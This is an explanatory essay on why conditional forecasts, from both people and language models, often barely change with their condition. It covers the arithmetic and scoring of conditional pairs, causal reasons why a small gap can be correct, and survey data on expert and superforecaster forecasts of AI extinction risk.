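# Insensitivity to the condition in human and language-model conditional forecasts

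## What does it mean for a forecast to ignore its condition?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome, Y, assuming that some other event, X, happens. For example, it might give the chance of a recession next year if the central bank raises interest rates. X is called the condition (or antecedent). Forecasters often also give the probability of Y if X does not happen, and the two forecasts together are called a conditional pair. The gap is the first probability minus the second, and it measures how much difference X makes to the forecaster's expectation of Y. Both people and language models (AI systems trained on text, which researchers now also use as forecasters) sometimes give two probabilities that barely differ, even when X seems consequential.

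A small gap is not in itself a mistake, since many events are unrelated. A forecast is insensitive to its condition when the stated gap is clearly smaller than the forecaster's own evidence warrants, or clearly smaller than the true gap, which is the same difference in the process that generates the outcomes, where it can be measured. In *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts*, Berge, Chang and Sinha (2019) use a related standard from economics, counting a forecast as conditional if revisions to the conditioning factor carry through faithfully to the rest of the forecast. They checked whether three well-known sets of American economic forecasts properly accounted for their own interest rate projections and found no strong evidence of systematic bias, so forecasters can pass such a test.

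### A conditional pair and how it resolves

Metaculus (2023), an online platform where the public forecasts events and is scored for accuracy, introduced conditional pairs in February 2023 with a question about Microsoft and Google. The condition, which the platform calls the parent question, was that Microsoft's search engine Bing would have at least 5% of the search market in March 2024. The outcome, or child question, was that the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave this outcome a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not, a gap of 12 percentage points.

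A conditional pair is useful because it can reveal a disagreement that separate forecasts would miss. Two people can agree about Bing's share and about Alphabet's value while holding very different views of how the two are related. The format is older than the Metaculus feature. In 2020, amanda@ought posted pairs on the same site for the research organisation Ought, in *Possible Worlds Series*, including one on the level of the S&P 500 share index with and without Donald Trump's re-election. *Possible Worlds Series* argued that every decision contains an implicit conditional forecast, and that stating both numbers lets forecasters check their views for consistency. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran from October 2023 to December 2024, asked for forecasts on both branches of a new conditional question each week.

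Only one branch of a conditional pair ever resolves. Once the condition is settled, the platform scores the forecasts that assumed the actual result and drops the others. Conditional prediction markets, in which people bet money on such questions, work the same way and refund everyone who bet on the branch that did not happen. In the Bing case, Metaculus' *Will Bing's search engine market share be at least 5% in March* (2023) drew 225 forecasters and resolved No. The child question, Schoenegger's *Will Alphabet's (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025?* (2023), also resolved No, in January 2025. The 44% forecast, which assumed No on the Bing question, could therefore be checked against an outcome. The 56% forecast never can be, and it could have stood at 5% or 95% without changing anybody's score. This is the basic difficulty in judging whether a forecaster ignores conditions,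 because the gap is the difference between two forecasts and only one of them can be checked in any single case.

### Where insensitivity shows up

Some arithmetic helps to see what a forecast that ignores its condition looks like. Take a forecaster who believes that X has a probability of 0.10, that Y has a probability of 0.60 if X happens, and that Y has a probability of 0.20 if X does not happen. In the usual notation, with the bar read as "given":

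- P(X) = 0.10
- P(Y | X) = 0.60
- P(Y | not-X) = 0.20

These three numbers fix a fourth, the unconditional estimate P(Y), which is the probability of Y with nothing assumed about X. Y can come about in two ways, together with X or without it, and the law of total probability adds up the two:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not-X) × P(Y | not-X) = 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24

The unconditional estimate is thus a weighted average of the two branches, and it lies closer to the likelier one. Here it is 0.04 above the not-X branch, which is at 0.20, and 0.36 below the X branch. In general, the not-X branch differs from P(Y) by P(X) times the gap between the branches, and the X branch differs from it by (1 − P(X)) times the gap. When the condition is rare, the not-X branch must therefore be close to the unconditional estimate. By the time the Bing question closed, forecasters gave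 the condition a 0.5% chance. At that probability, even a gap of 0.40 would put the not-X branch only 0.2 percentage points from the unconditional estimate.

So when X is unlikely, a not-X forecast close to the unconditional estimate is not evidence of insensitivity. Anyone testing for insensitivity has to look at the X branch. A second forecaster who ignored the condition would state 0.24 in both branches. That forecaster would agree with the first on P(X) and P(Y) and differ by only 0.04 on the not-X branch, but would differ by 0.36 on the X branch.

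People's stated probabilities do not always obey this law. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives the example of an expert who first puts an event at about 10%. The expert then thinks about a related question and estimates the chance of each answer and the chance of the event under each. Together, these estimates imply 13%. Molly argues that the discrepancy is useful because thinking through the condition has clarified the expert's view. "The unconditional estimate" can therefore mean either a number someone stated directly or one implied by their other estimates, and a comparison has to use the same meaning throughout.

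### How to measure the gap

The plainest measure of the gap is the difference, 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 in the running example, and "the gap" without further comment means this one. Another is the ratio, 0.60 / 0.20 = 3: Y is three times as likely if X happens. The remaining measure compares odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen, so 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 0.20 to odds of 0.25. The first is six times the second, and the natural logarithm of six, 1.79, is the log-odds difference. The measures can rank the same conditional pairs in quite different orders:

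| Conditional pair | Given X | Given not-X | Difference | Ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 1.79 |
| Bing and Alphabet | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.48 |
| A rare outcome | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| A nearly certain outcome | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 2.40 |

The difference is most misleading for outcomes with a probability of 1% or less. In the third row, the condition triples the risk, which may matter a great deal if Y is a catastrophe, but the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, so the forecaster seems to ignore X. Rounding makes this worse, because a forecaster who answers in whole percentage points would write 0% in both branches, and the recorded forecasts would not show the effect of X.

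The ratio has the opposite weakness at the top of the scale. In the last row it is only 1.1, although the chance that Y does not happen falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. The ratio also depends on whether the outcome is stated as Y or not-Y. In the running example, X triples the chance of Y and halves the chance of not-Y, and both statements describe the same belief. For rare outcomes the ratio is informative but unstable, because a forecaster who wavers between 0.1% and 0.2% in one branch doubles or halves it with little change in belief.

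The log-odds difference has the same size whether one asks about Y or not-Y, so it treats changes near 0% and near 100% alike. But very small probabilities can produce very large differences. A move from 0.01% to 0.1% gives a log-odds difference of 2.3, more than the running example's 1.79, though the probability of Y has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If a forecaster states 0% or 100%, the difference has no finite value. The measure is usually adequate for ordinary probabilities, but for rare outcomes it should be reported with one of the other measures and the raw numbers.

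### What the gap is worth in accuracy

A forecaster's incentive to think about a condition depends on how much it improves the score. A common scoring rule goes back to a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a yes-or-no question, today's usual version of the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.60 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. (The original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

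Brier pointed out that forecasters who cannot tell one occasion from another do best by stating the long-run frequency every time. If it rains on three days in ten, they should say 0.3 each day. Someone who ignores the condition is in the same position, stating 0.24 whether or not X happens. If the running example's numbers are right, that forecaster can expect a score of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824. A forecaster who uses the condition can expect 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 when X happens and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 when it does not, which averages out, with weights of 0.10 and 0.90, at 0.168. The improvement is 0.0144. It follows a simple formula:

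Expected improvement = P(X) × (1 − P(X)) × gap² = 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40² = 0.0144

No information could improve the score by more than 0.1824, because somebody who knew for certain whether Y would happen would score zero. Knowing X provides only about 8% of that improvement, even though X triples the chance of Y. The improvement is this small because the formula squares the gap and multiplies it by P(X) × (1 − P(X)). Halving the gap therefore cuts the improvement to a quarter, and the second factor is small whenever X is either unlikely or almost certain. With the same gap and P(X) = 0.5, the improvement would be 0.04.

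The penalty for ignoring the condition is also very uneven. In nine cases out of ten, X does not happen, and a forecaster who said 0.24 when 0.20 was right has an expected penalty of 0.04², or 0.0016. In the tenth case, X happens and the expected penalty is 0.36², or 0.1296. Nine-tenths of the total penalty therefore comes from the one-tenth of cases where X happens, and a forecaster could answer many questions before encountering such a case.

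Other measures of how informative a condition is behave similarly. Molly uses mutual information, which is zero when X and Y are independent and grows as knowing one removes uncertainty about the other. In the running example, it is about 0.05 bits, out of 0.80 bits of uncertainty about Y. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, calculates a "value of information" that also accounts for both the probability of X and the size of the update.

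### Finding that X has happened and making it happen

"If X happens" can mean two things. An observational forecast, P(Y | X), is about a world in which we learn that X has happened, and it takes into account whatever X reveals about the rest of that world. An interventional forecast, P(Y | do(X)), is about a world in which someone brings X about from outside, so X reveals nothing about its usual causes. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) formalizes the interventional case by describing a system as a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its causes. To represent do(X), it deletes the equation for X and sets X to the chosen value. The variables that X influences still respond to this change, but the usual causes of X stay as they were.

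*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the distinction with a barometer. A low reading raises the probability of rain because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not affect the weather. (The paper gives the probability of rain after such tampering as zero, which must be a slip, because the tampering leaves the probability unchanged and only the gap is zero.) A forecaster can therefore be right to have both a large observational gap and an interventional gap of zero.

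In questions about politics or business, it is harder to separate what a condition would cause from what it would reveal. Dynomight's essay on using conditional markets to make decisions, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, considers the risk of nuclear war if an American president sends the military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The clash of forces might lead to escalation, but the order would also show that the president was in a mood to take risks and might do other dangerous things. In an ordinary conditional pair, forecasters are asked for the observational forecast, which includes both considerations.

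What a condition causes and what it is evidence of can also change a forecast in opposite directions. The experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought human extinction from AI more than twice as likely if AI systems first did serious but limited harm, a "warning shot", than if they did not (only four to six experts answered each such question). One reader objected that a warning shot could alarm governments into acting and so reduce the danger, even though it would be a sign that AI was more dangerous than people had thought. A forecaster who considers both effects might reasonably give similar probabilities with and without the condition. A forecaster who answers the interventional question when the other was meant may also appear to ignore the condition without doing so. Some designers therefore separate the two questions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide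 to a commercial AI forecasting tool, directs users to a different function when they control the condition.

### Candidate explanations

When the question is clear but the two forecasts are still almost equal, FutureSearch tells its users that the condition does not bear on the outcome, and calls that a real finding. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, written by a staff member of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, offers a less certain interpretation. The foundation had paid for forecasts of five American indicators, each conditional on whether Trump won the 2020 election, and forecasters expected the three economic ones to turn out much the same either way. The paper suggests that the choice of president may have little effect on such figures, or that conditional forecasts may be poor at registering differences that matter.

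The second reading needs a mechanism, and there are several to choose from. With real independence included, the candidates are these:

- **Real independence:** X has little or no bearing on Y, and the small gap is correct.
- **Anchoring:** the forecaster starts from the unconditional estimate, which is already at hand, and adjusts it too little for each branch.
- **A supposition not taken seriously:** the forecaster gives an event that the question merely assumes less weight than the same event would get as news.
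- **A weak causal model:** the forecaster has no worked-out idea of how X would affect Y, or of what X would reveal about the world, and so has nothing from which to derive a different number.

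## How small are the gaps that human forecasters report?

Some of the most detailed data on conditional forecasts concern a rare and distant outcome, human extinction caused by AI. Most forecasters in these studies changed their estimates only slightly when they assumed a condition, and many did not change them at all. A few raised theirs tenfold or more, and they account for much of the change in the averages.

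### Conditions chosen because they should matter

McCaslin and colleagues looked for conditions that would change people's minds about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate records, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as world population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable suggestions and turned the results into 75 forecasting questions.

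Eight superforecasters answered all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, and then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Including a follow-up survey, they gave careful answers to 23 questions, 13 from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts answered random parts of the shortlist. The superforecasters began with an average unconditional estimate of 0.25%, and the experts began with 16.8%.

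Respondents stated P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X), where Y is extinction. P(Y | not-X) follows from these three by the law of total probability, so respondents did not have to state it. The two conditional probabilities are therefore guaranteed to be consistent with P(X) and P(Y), but they cannot show what respondents would have answered if asked about a world without X.

The table shows selected results. Relative risk is P(Y | X) divided by P(Y), so a value of 1.0 means that assuming the condition did not change the estimate. The score, explained below, measures how informative the condition is.

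| Condition | Superforecasters: P(X) | Relative risk | Score | Experts: P(X) | Relative risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| AI systems lock many people out of money, voting, housing or work by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
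| High investment in AI and poor signs for safety by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No general AI system that experts judge to be safely aligned with human aims by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |
| A machine outscores most of a panel of graduate students in a test by 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19% |
| AI systems buy goods and services on their own on a large scale by 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |

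Some of these gaps are large. If AI systems locked people out of important parts of life, the experts' relative risk of 1.9 would raise their average estimate from about 17% to about 32%. For the power-seeking system, the researchers reported relative risks for both outcomes, averaging 1.4 if the shutdown happens and 0.6 if it does not. Applied to the same starting point, these give estimates of about 24% and about 10%, a gap of 14 percentage points.

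Relative risk understates such contrasts, because P(Y) already includes the chance that X happens. If X has a probability of 0.30 and a relative risk of 1.5, P(Y|X) is 1.9 times P(Y|not-X).

### What the information score measures

McCaslin and colleagues ranked their questions by "percentage of maximum value of information". The calculation begins with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no outcome whose probability moves from q to p, it is:

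D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is zero if the probability does not move. The value of information is the average of the divergences in the two branches, weighted by how likely each branch is. The last step divides it by the entropy of Y, which is the value of learning for certain whether Y will happen:

Score = [P(X) × D(P(Y | X), P(Y)) + P(not-X) × D(P(Y | not-X), P(Y))] / H(Y)

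where H(Y) = −P(Y) × log P(Y) − P(not-Y) × log P(not-Y). A score of 100% would mean that X settles the question, and a score of 0% that X makes no difference to the forecast.

Even a large gap scores low on this scale. In the previous section's running example, X had a probability of 0.10, and Y had a probability of 0.60 if X happened and 0.20 if it didn't. The divergence is 0.423 bits in the X branch and 0.0066 bits in the not-X branch, for a weighted average of 0.048. The entropy of Y is 0.795 bits, so the score is 6.1%. (The 8% calculated earlier for this forecaster was a share of the Brier score, which measures information differently.) A gap of 40 percentage points would thus score just below the best of the 23 questions, which scored 6.34%.

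A low score therefore does not prove insensitivity, because the condition may simply be improbable. The forecaster with the most extreme view of the lock-out question gave the lock-out a probability of 0.5%, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This response scores 25% under the formula, which matches the figure McCaslin and colleagues reported for that forecaster. If the same forecaster had thought the lock-out a tenth as likely, with the same P(Y) and the same hundredfold increase, the score would have been about a tenth as high.

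The low scores near the bottom of the table need a different explanation, because the superforecasters gave those conditions probabilities of 35% and 53%. At such probabilities, a low score implies a small gap. For example, a forecaster who puts extinction at 0.25% and autonomous purchasing by AI at 35% would score 0.02% only if they put extinction at about 0.27% if the condition is met and 0.24% if it isn't.

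Whether gaps this small are too small is harder to judge. The experts found both conditions more informative than the superforecasters did, but they started from a much higher estimate of the danger. The superforecasters might reasonably respond little to a machine that matches graduate students by 2040 if they expected such machines anyway. All eight also took part in the institute's study of disagreement about AI, described below, in which the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

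### How individual answers differ from the averages

A group's average probability and average relative risk can form a pair of views that no single forecaster could consistently hold. On the lock-out question, the superforecasters' average for P(X) was 16% and their average relative risk was 13.4. Multiplying P(X) by the relative risk gives the share of the total risk that comes with X, which cannot exceed 100%, but these averages give 214%.

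The discrepancy arises because one of the eight forecasters raised the risk a hundredfold, as described above. Of the other seven, three raised their estimate, one lowered it and three did not change it, and the average relative risk among the seven was about 1. The group average of 13.4 therefore comes almost entirely from one person. The three who did not change their estimate had a gap of exactly zero, even though an expert had proposed the question because it ought to matter and it ranked first among the questions for 2030.

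The same pattern holds across the questions that came from the interviews. The superforecasters' average relative risk was 3.6 for questions resolving in 2030 and 4.6 for those resolving between 2050 and 2070, but the middle half of the answers ran from 1.0 to 1.5 for both sets of questions. At least a quarter of the answers were at or below 1.0, and about three-quarters were no higher than 1.5. The experts' answers were also mostly modest, with a middle half of 1.0 to 1.2 for the earlier questions and 1.0 to 2.0 for the later ones. The study gives no fuller distribution of gaps, but these ranges suggest that small or zero responses are common even for conditions selected to provoke large ones.

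The averages are misleading in the expert sample too. A single person who held the experts' average beliefs on the lock-out question would score about 10%, but the experts' individual scores averaged only 1.26%. McCaslin and colleagues warned that the average updates sometimes told "quite a different story" from the scores. The rough doubling of the extinction estimate is therefore weak evidence about a typical expert, especially because only five experts answered that question and one of them tripled their estimate.

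People responded more to conditions they had thought of themselves. In the interviews, the average relative risk was 1.89, and the middle half of the values ranged from 1.3 to 2. This is partly a selection effect, because the researchers had asked for events that would change the interviewee's own estimate. The wording also changed between the interview and the survey, because vague ideas had to become questions with clear resolutions. An event that seemed alarming in conversation might seem less so once exact thresholds defined it.

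The forecasters also made mistakes that exaggerated the effect of a condition. Their first answers often implied that X and Y together were more likely than Y alone, which is impossible. This is the conjunction fallacy, and in these cases the stated P(Y | X) was too high given the stated P(X) and P(Y). They were asked to revise such answers. This check could not detect the opposite mistake, because someone who repeats P(Y) after every condition always passes it.

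### How stable the answers were

For most shortlisted questions, McCaslin and colleagues had answers from the same superforecasters in both the one-minute round and the 20-minute round two months later. If the gap reflects a settled belief about how X bears on Y, it should be similar in both rounds. For questions resolving in 2030, the correlation between the two rounds' scores was 0.03.

One condition was that revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, would double every two years until 2030. In the quick round, every respondent had a score of zero. In the longer round, the average score was 1.68%, the second highest for 2030, with an average relative risk of 2.5. The original zeros may have reflected a lack of thought, but events in the intervening months may also have changed people's views. More time did not generally produce larger gaps. The average score for a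 question about AI in nuclear weapons systems fell from 1.66% to 0.68%, and one about deceptive AI fell from 1.32% to 0.98%.

The forecaster with the hundredfold update gave scores that changed especially sharply between rounds. Their score on the lock-out question rose from 1.8% to 25%, while their score on whether small groups could soon make extinction-level pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%. The wording of the pathogen question also changed, which may explain part of that fall, but the wording of the lock-out question did not.

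Answers about 2050 to 2070 seemed much more stable, with an overall correlation of 0.99, but the two highest-scoring questions, on mass deaths and power-seeking, probably account for much of that correlation. For the remaining questions, which all scored below 1%, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4. Small gaps were therefore measured poorly, and a single answer is weak evidence that a forecaster considers X irrelevant.

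Gaps grew when the researchers combined conditions. They asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events: the lock-out, feasible extinction-level pathogens, mass deaths with an ineffectual response, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. The group's average estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.94% to about 10% if all four happened (10.7 times the starting estimate) and fell to about 0.3% if none did (0.3 times). The starting estimate was higher than in the earlier survey because two of the seven had raised their unconditional estimates substantially. As a group, the same people who reported small gaps for many single conditions therefore distinguished sharply between combinations of conditions.

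### Two camps and the evidence that might bring them together

In a related project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied how far future events would reduce an existing disagreement. They brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. Participants forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

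Discussion changed the estimates little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median from 25% to 20%. The participants also looked for "cruxes", conditions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates of the catastrophe, and gave forecasts on 33 of them. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the disagreement from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

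The 5% is a poor guide to the size of either person's gap, so it is weak evidence of large-scale insensitivity. Two illustrative forecasts from Rosenberg and colleagues help to show why. In the first, a concerned participant has an unconditional estimate of 25% and gives a condition a 20% chance. They would put the catastrophe at 6.2% if the condition happened and 29.7% if it did not. In the second, a sceptic at 1% also gives a condition a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it did not. By the formula above, the two conditions score only about 5% and 10%, but the concerned participant's gap is 23.5 percentage points, and the sceptic's estimate is about eight times as high if the condition happens as if it does not.

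Now suppose that both were responding to the same condition. If it happened, their disagreement would shrink from 24 points to less than 3. If it did not, it would grow to just over 29. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives:

0.20 × 2.83 + 0.80 × 29.29 = 24.0

The expected disagreement is unchanged, even though both people respond strongly. Each person's two branches must average out to that person's unconditional estimate, so if they agree on P(X), the difference between them must average out to the original difference. The expected disagreement in percentage points can shrink only if they disagree about how likely X is. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly said in its summary of the project that if one question could be expected to remove much of a large disagreement, the participants would probably disagree less already.

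The sceptics' low starting point also limited how far they could move. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues found that at least half the participants in each group had some question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen, which is a substantial response by the standard of the running example.

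The project also suggested one reason why two people who both take the condition seriously can give different gaps. If they are asked to assume that an AI system will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine a system fighting off powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically meets the resolution criteria. Each then forecasts from the version of the condition that seems most likely to them, so the sceptic's gap is small partly because the imagined event is milder.

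One kind of condition, whether a forecaster's own peers would change their minds about the risk, was highly informative to both camps. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was more likely because such a change would signal surprising new information than because people defer to their peers. If so, the forecasters were responding to what the condition reveals, since a peer's change of mind does not itself make AI more dangerous.

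### Economic growth under rapid progress

Economists reported a small gap for economic growth, an outcome that is neither rare nor as remote as extinction. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), they forecast growth of about 2.5% a year unconditionally and about 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly. Explanations for the small gap differ. One is that the economists did not fully work out the consequences of rapid progress, so their conditional forecast is too close to the unconditional one. The other is that real bottlenecks would hold the economy back, however capable AI became.

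How small the difference looks depends partly on how it is expressed. One percentage point is a modest change in an annual growth rate, but after 20 years an economy growing at 3.5% would be about 21% larger than one growing at 2.5%. The comparison also understates the gap between forecasts with and without rapid progress, because the unconditional forecast already includes the possibility of rapid progress. If that possibility had a probability of 20%, for example, the average forecast without rapid progress would be 2.25%, and the gap would be 1.25 points.

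None of this settles the dispute, because an economist who had worked out the effect of bottlenecks and one who had just raised the usual growth rate slightly could both answer 3.5%. To tell them apart, we would need to know which bottlenecks they had in mind and whether their forecasts would rise if the question ruled those bottlenecks out.

### Conditional pairs on public platforms

The forecasts described so far all come from surveys about AI, and the two on extinction and catastrophe had small samples and unusually difficult questions. Public platforms could provide a broader picture, since the conditional pairs on Metaculus, including those from its Conditional Cup, cover many subjects. But nobody appears to have published a count of how many pairs have a gap of one percentage point, five or twenty, so it is unclear how common small gaps are among human forecasters.

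The ten platform questions that McCaslin and colleagues tested are no substitute. All ten scored 0.28% or less, and the interview questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for that year. But the scores measure how informative the questions are about extinction, and the platform question writers had mostly chosen events that were interesting in themselves. A question about whether an AI system can make a film, for example, may be excellent for other purposes but provide almost no information about whether humanity will survive the century.

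A useful census of these gaps would record the probability of each condition as well as the forecasts for both branches. It would also account for who chose the conditions, because people who write conditional pairs usually pick events they expect to matter, so the gaps on a platform may well be larger than for events paired at random. It would need to include individual forecasts, since a community median may hardly change when some members raise their estimates and others lower them. Without such a census, there is no way to tell whether the 12-point gap in the Bing and Alphabet pair was typical of the platform or unusually large.

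## When is a small gap correct?

FutureSearch takes a small gap to mean that the condition X does not bear on the outcome Y. That inference is reliable only if the forecaster would notice a dependence between them. If "does not bear on" means only that learning X should not change a forecast of Y, a small gap from a competent forecaster is enough to show it. A small gap is not enough to show that X has no influence on Y, because one event can cause another without making it any more or less likely overall.

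FutureSearch's forecasting method does not remove either difficulty. Its tool forecasts both branches together and gives one rationale for the pair, which keeps them coherent and avoids accidental differences that separate runs might produce. But a rationale that left X out would also lead to two equal branches.

### Conditions that make little difference

The simplest reason for a small gap is that the two events are unrelated. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the formal test: X is irrelevant to Y if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. For example, if X has a probability of 0.30 and Y has a probability of 0.20, the probability that both happen should be 0.06 if X is irrelevant to Y.

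This explanation is more believable when someone chose the condition because it was interesting in its own right than when experts picked it because they expected it to matter. Suppose a forecaster notices 80% of real dependences and never reports one that doesn't exist. If half the conditions on a list matter, 17% of this forecaster's small gaps will be mistakes. If experts picked the conditions they expected to matter, and nine in ten do, the figure rises to 64%.

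Even people who try to write relevant conditions may not succeed. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small 2023 tournament in which half the participants wrote questions that might inform a harder question, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half made forecasts that showed how informative each question was, without knowing who had written it. By this measure, questions from a language model trained for the task were more informative on average than questions written by people.

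A condition X that strongly affects Y on its own can also change the forecast very little if Y has many other sufficient causes. Suppose X would bring about Y half the time if nothing else did, independently of the other causes. If those causes already give Y a probability of 0.95, X can make a difference only in the remaining 5% of cases, so it raises the probability by 2.5 percentage points, to 0.975. If they give Y a probability of only 0.10, X raises it by 45 points, to 0.55.

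Sometimes X changes how Y happens but not whether it happens. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, discusses an example from philosophy in which a dog bites off a terrorist's right thumb, so the terrorist sets off a bomb with his left hand instead. The bite doesn't change the probability of an explosion, so a forecaster would be right to give the same number with and without it. If the question were which hand the terrorist will use, the correct gap would be very large.

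Often the condition in a question is only a proxy for the event that matters, because that event is hard to define or measure. Call the important event Z, and suppose that Y has a probability of 0.60 with Z and 0.20 without it. Suppose also that X tells us about Y only through Z. If Z has a probability of 0.55 when X happens and 0.45 when it does not, the gap for X is:

(0.55 − 0.45) × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.04

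A forecaster who believes that Z matters a great deal can therefore be right to state a gap of four percentage points for X. A threshold on a published test of AI ability may be this kind of proxy for the abilities that worry people.

A small gap can also be correct because the question closes before X has had time to affect the outcome. Suppose Y has a 2% chance of happening in any year in which it has not happened yet, and X triples that chance, but only after five years. If the question closes after five years, the correct gap is zero. If it closes after 20 years, the probability of Y is about 33% without X and 64% with it, a gap of 31 points.

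### Responses that offset the condition

People often act to prevent the consequences of an event, and a forecaster who expects them to succeed should give similar numbers in both branches. Weinberger uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel. A city improves its roads, which encourages people to drive faster and would by itself increase traffic deaths, so the city hires just enough extra police to keep deaths where they were. Better roads still make driving more dangerous if nothing else changes, but the expected number of deaths is the same with or without the improvement.

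Financial markets may have behaved similarly when Donald Trump announced tariffs. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* claims that prices moved only about a tenth as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to stay, because traders thought the government would respond to a fall in the market. It gives no calculation for this figure, but the mechanism is plausible.

A small gap is also correct whenever something keeps the forecast quantity steady. Washington Monthly quotes an economics blog that describes a driver trying to keep a constant speed on a hilly road. A passenger can rightly forecast the same speed whether or not the road climbs. Building a hill in the car's path would not slow it much either, because the driver would press the accelerator harder. The observational and interventional gaps for the hill are therefore both close to zero.

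Unlike the hill, the pedal has an observational gap close to zero but a large interventional gap. It goes down mostly on climbs, so seeing it go down barely helps predict the car's speed, but the car would go faster if a passenger reached across and pressed it. When a forecaster explains a small gap by saying that others will respond, it matters whether the condition is like the hill or like the pedal.

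In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, Andersen (2013) argues that systems which have evolved to maintain an equilibrium are highly likely to hide causal links in this way. Faithfulness is the assumption that causally connected variables are statistically dependent, except where the causal structure itself implies that they are independent. Without it, we can't infer from a zero gap that X has no effect. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) also expects the assumption to fail widely in self-regulating systems.

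### A zero gap with a large effect

Faithfulness also fails when X is connected to Y in two ways that cancel out. *When Dependence Disappears* describes a well-known example, originally from Hesslow, about birth control pills and thrombosis (blood clots). The pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pills have the same risk as women who don't. Because the pills cause both effects, giving a woman the pills would not change her overall risk either.

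When one of the two connections is a hidden common cause, the observational gap can be zero even though causing X would make a large difference. In an invented example, a hidden danger, D, has a probability of 0.5. A warning shot, X, has a probability of 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if not. Without a warning shot, a catastrophe, Y, has a probability of 0.20 if the danger is real and 0.02 if not. When a warning shot happens, people take precautions that multiply both risks by 0.516.

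The warning shot is evidence of danger, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Its overall probability is:

P(X) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The probability that the danger is real is therefore 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 after a warning shot. If there is none, it is 0.20 / 0.60, or one in three. The risk of catastrophe in the two branches is then:

P(Y | X) = (0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.02) × 0.516 = 0.155 × 0.516 = 0.08

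P(Y | not-X) = 1/3 × 0.20 + 2/3 × 0.02 = 0.08

The news that a warning shot has happened almost doubles the risk, from 0.08 to 0.155, and the response brings it back to 0.08. These effects cancel, so 0.08 is the right answer in both branches. The experts who thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot must have given the news more weight than the response.

Now suppose that someone could bring about a warning shot, or prevent one, whether or not the danger is real. The intervention would provide no evidence about D, which would keep its probability of 0.5. The interventional forecasts are:

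P(Y | do(not-X)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

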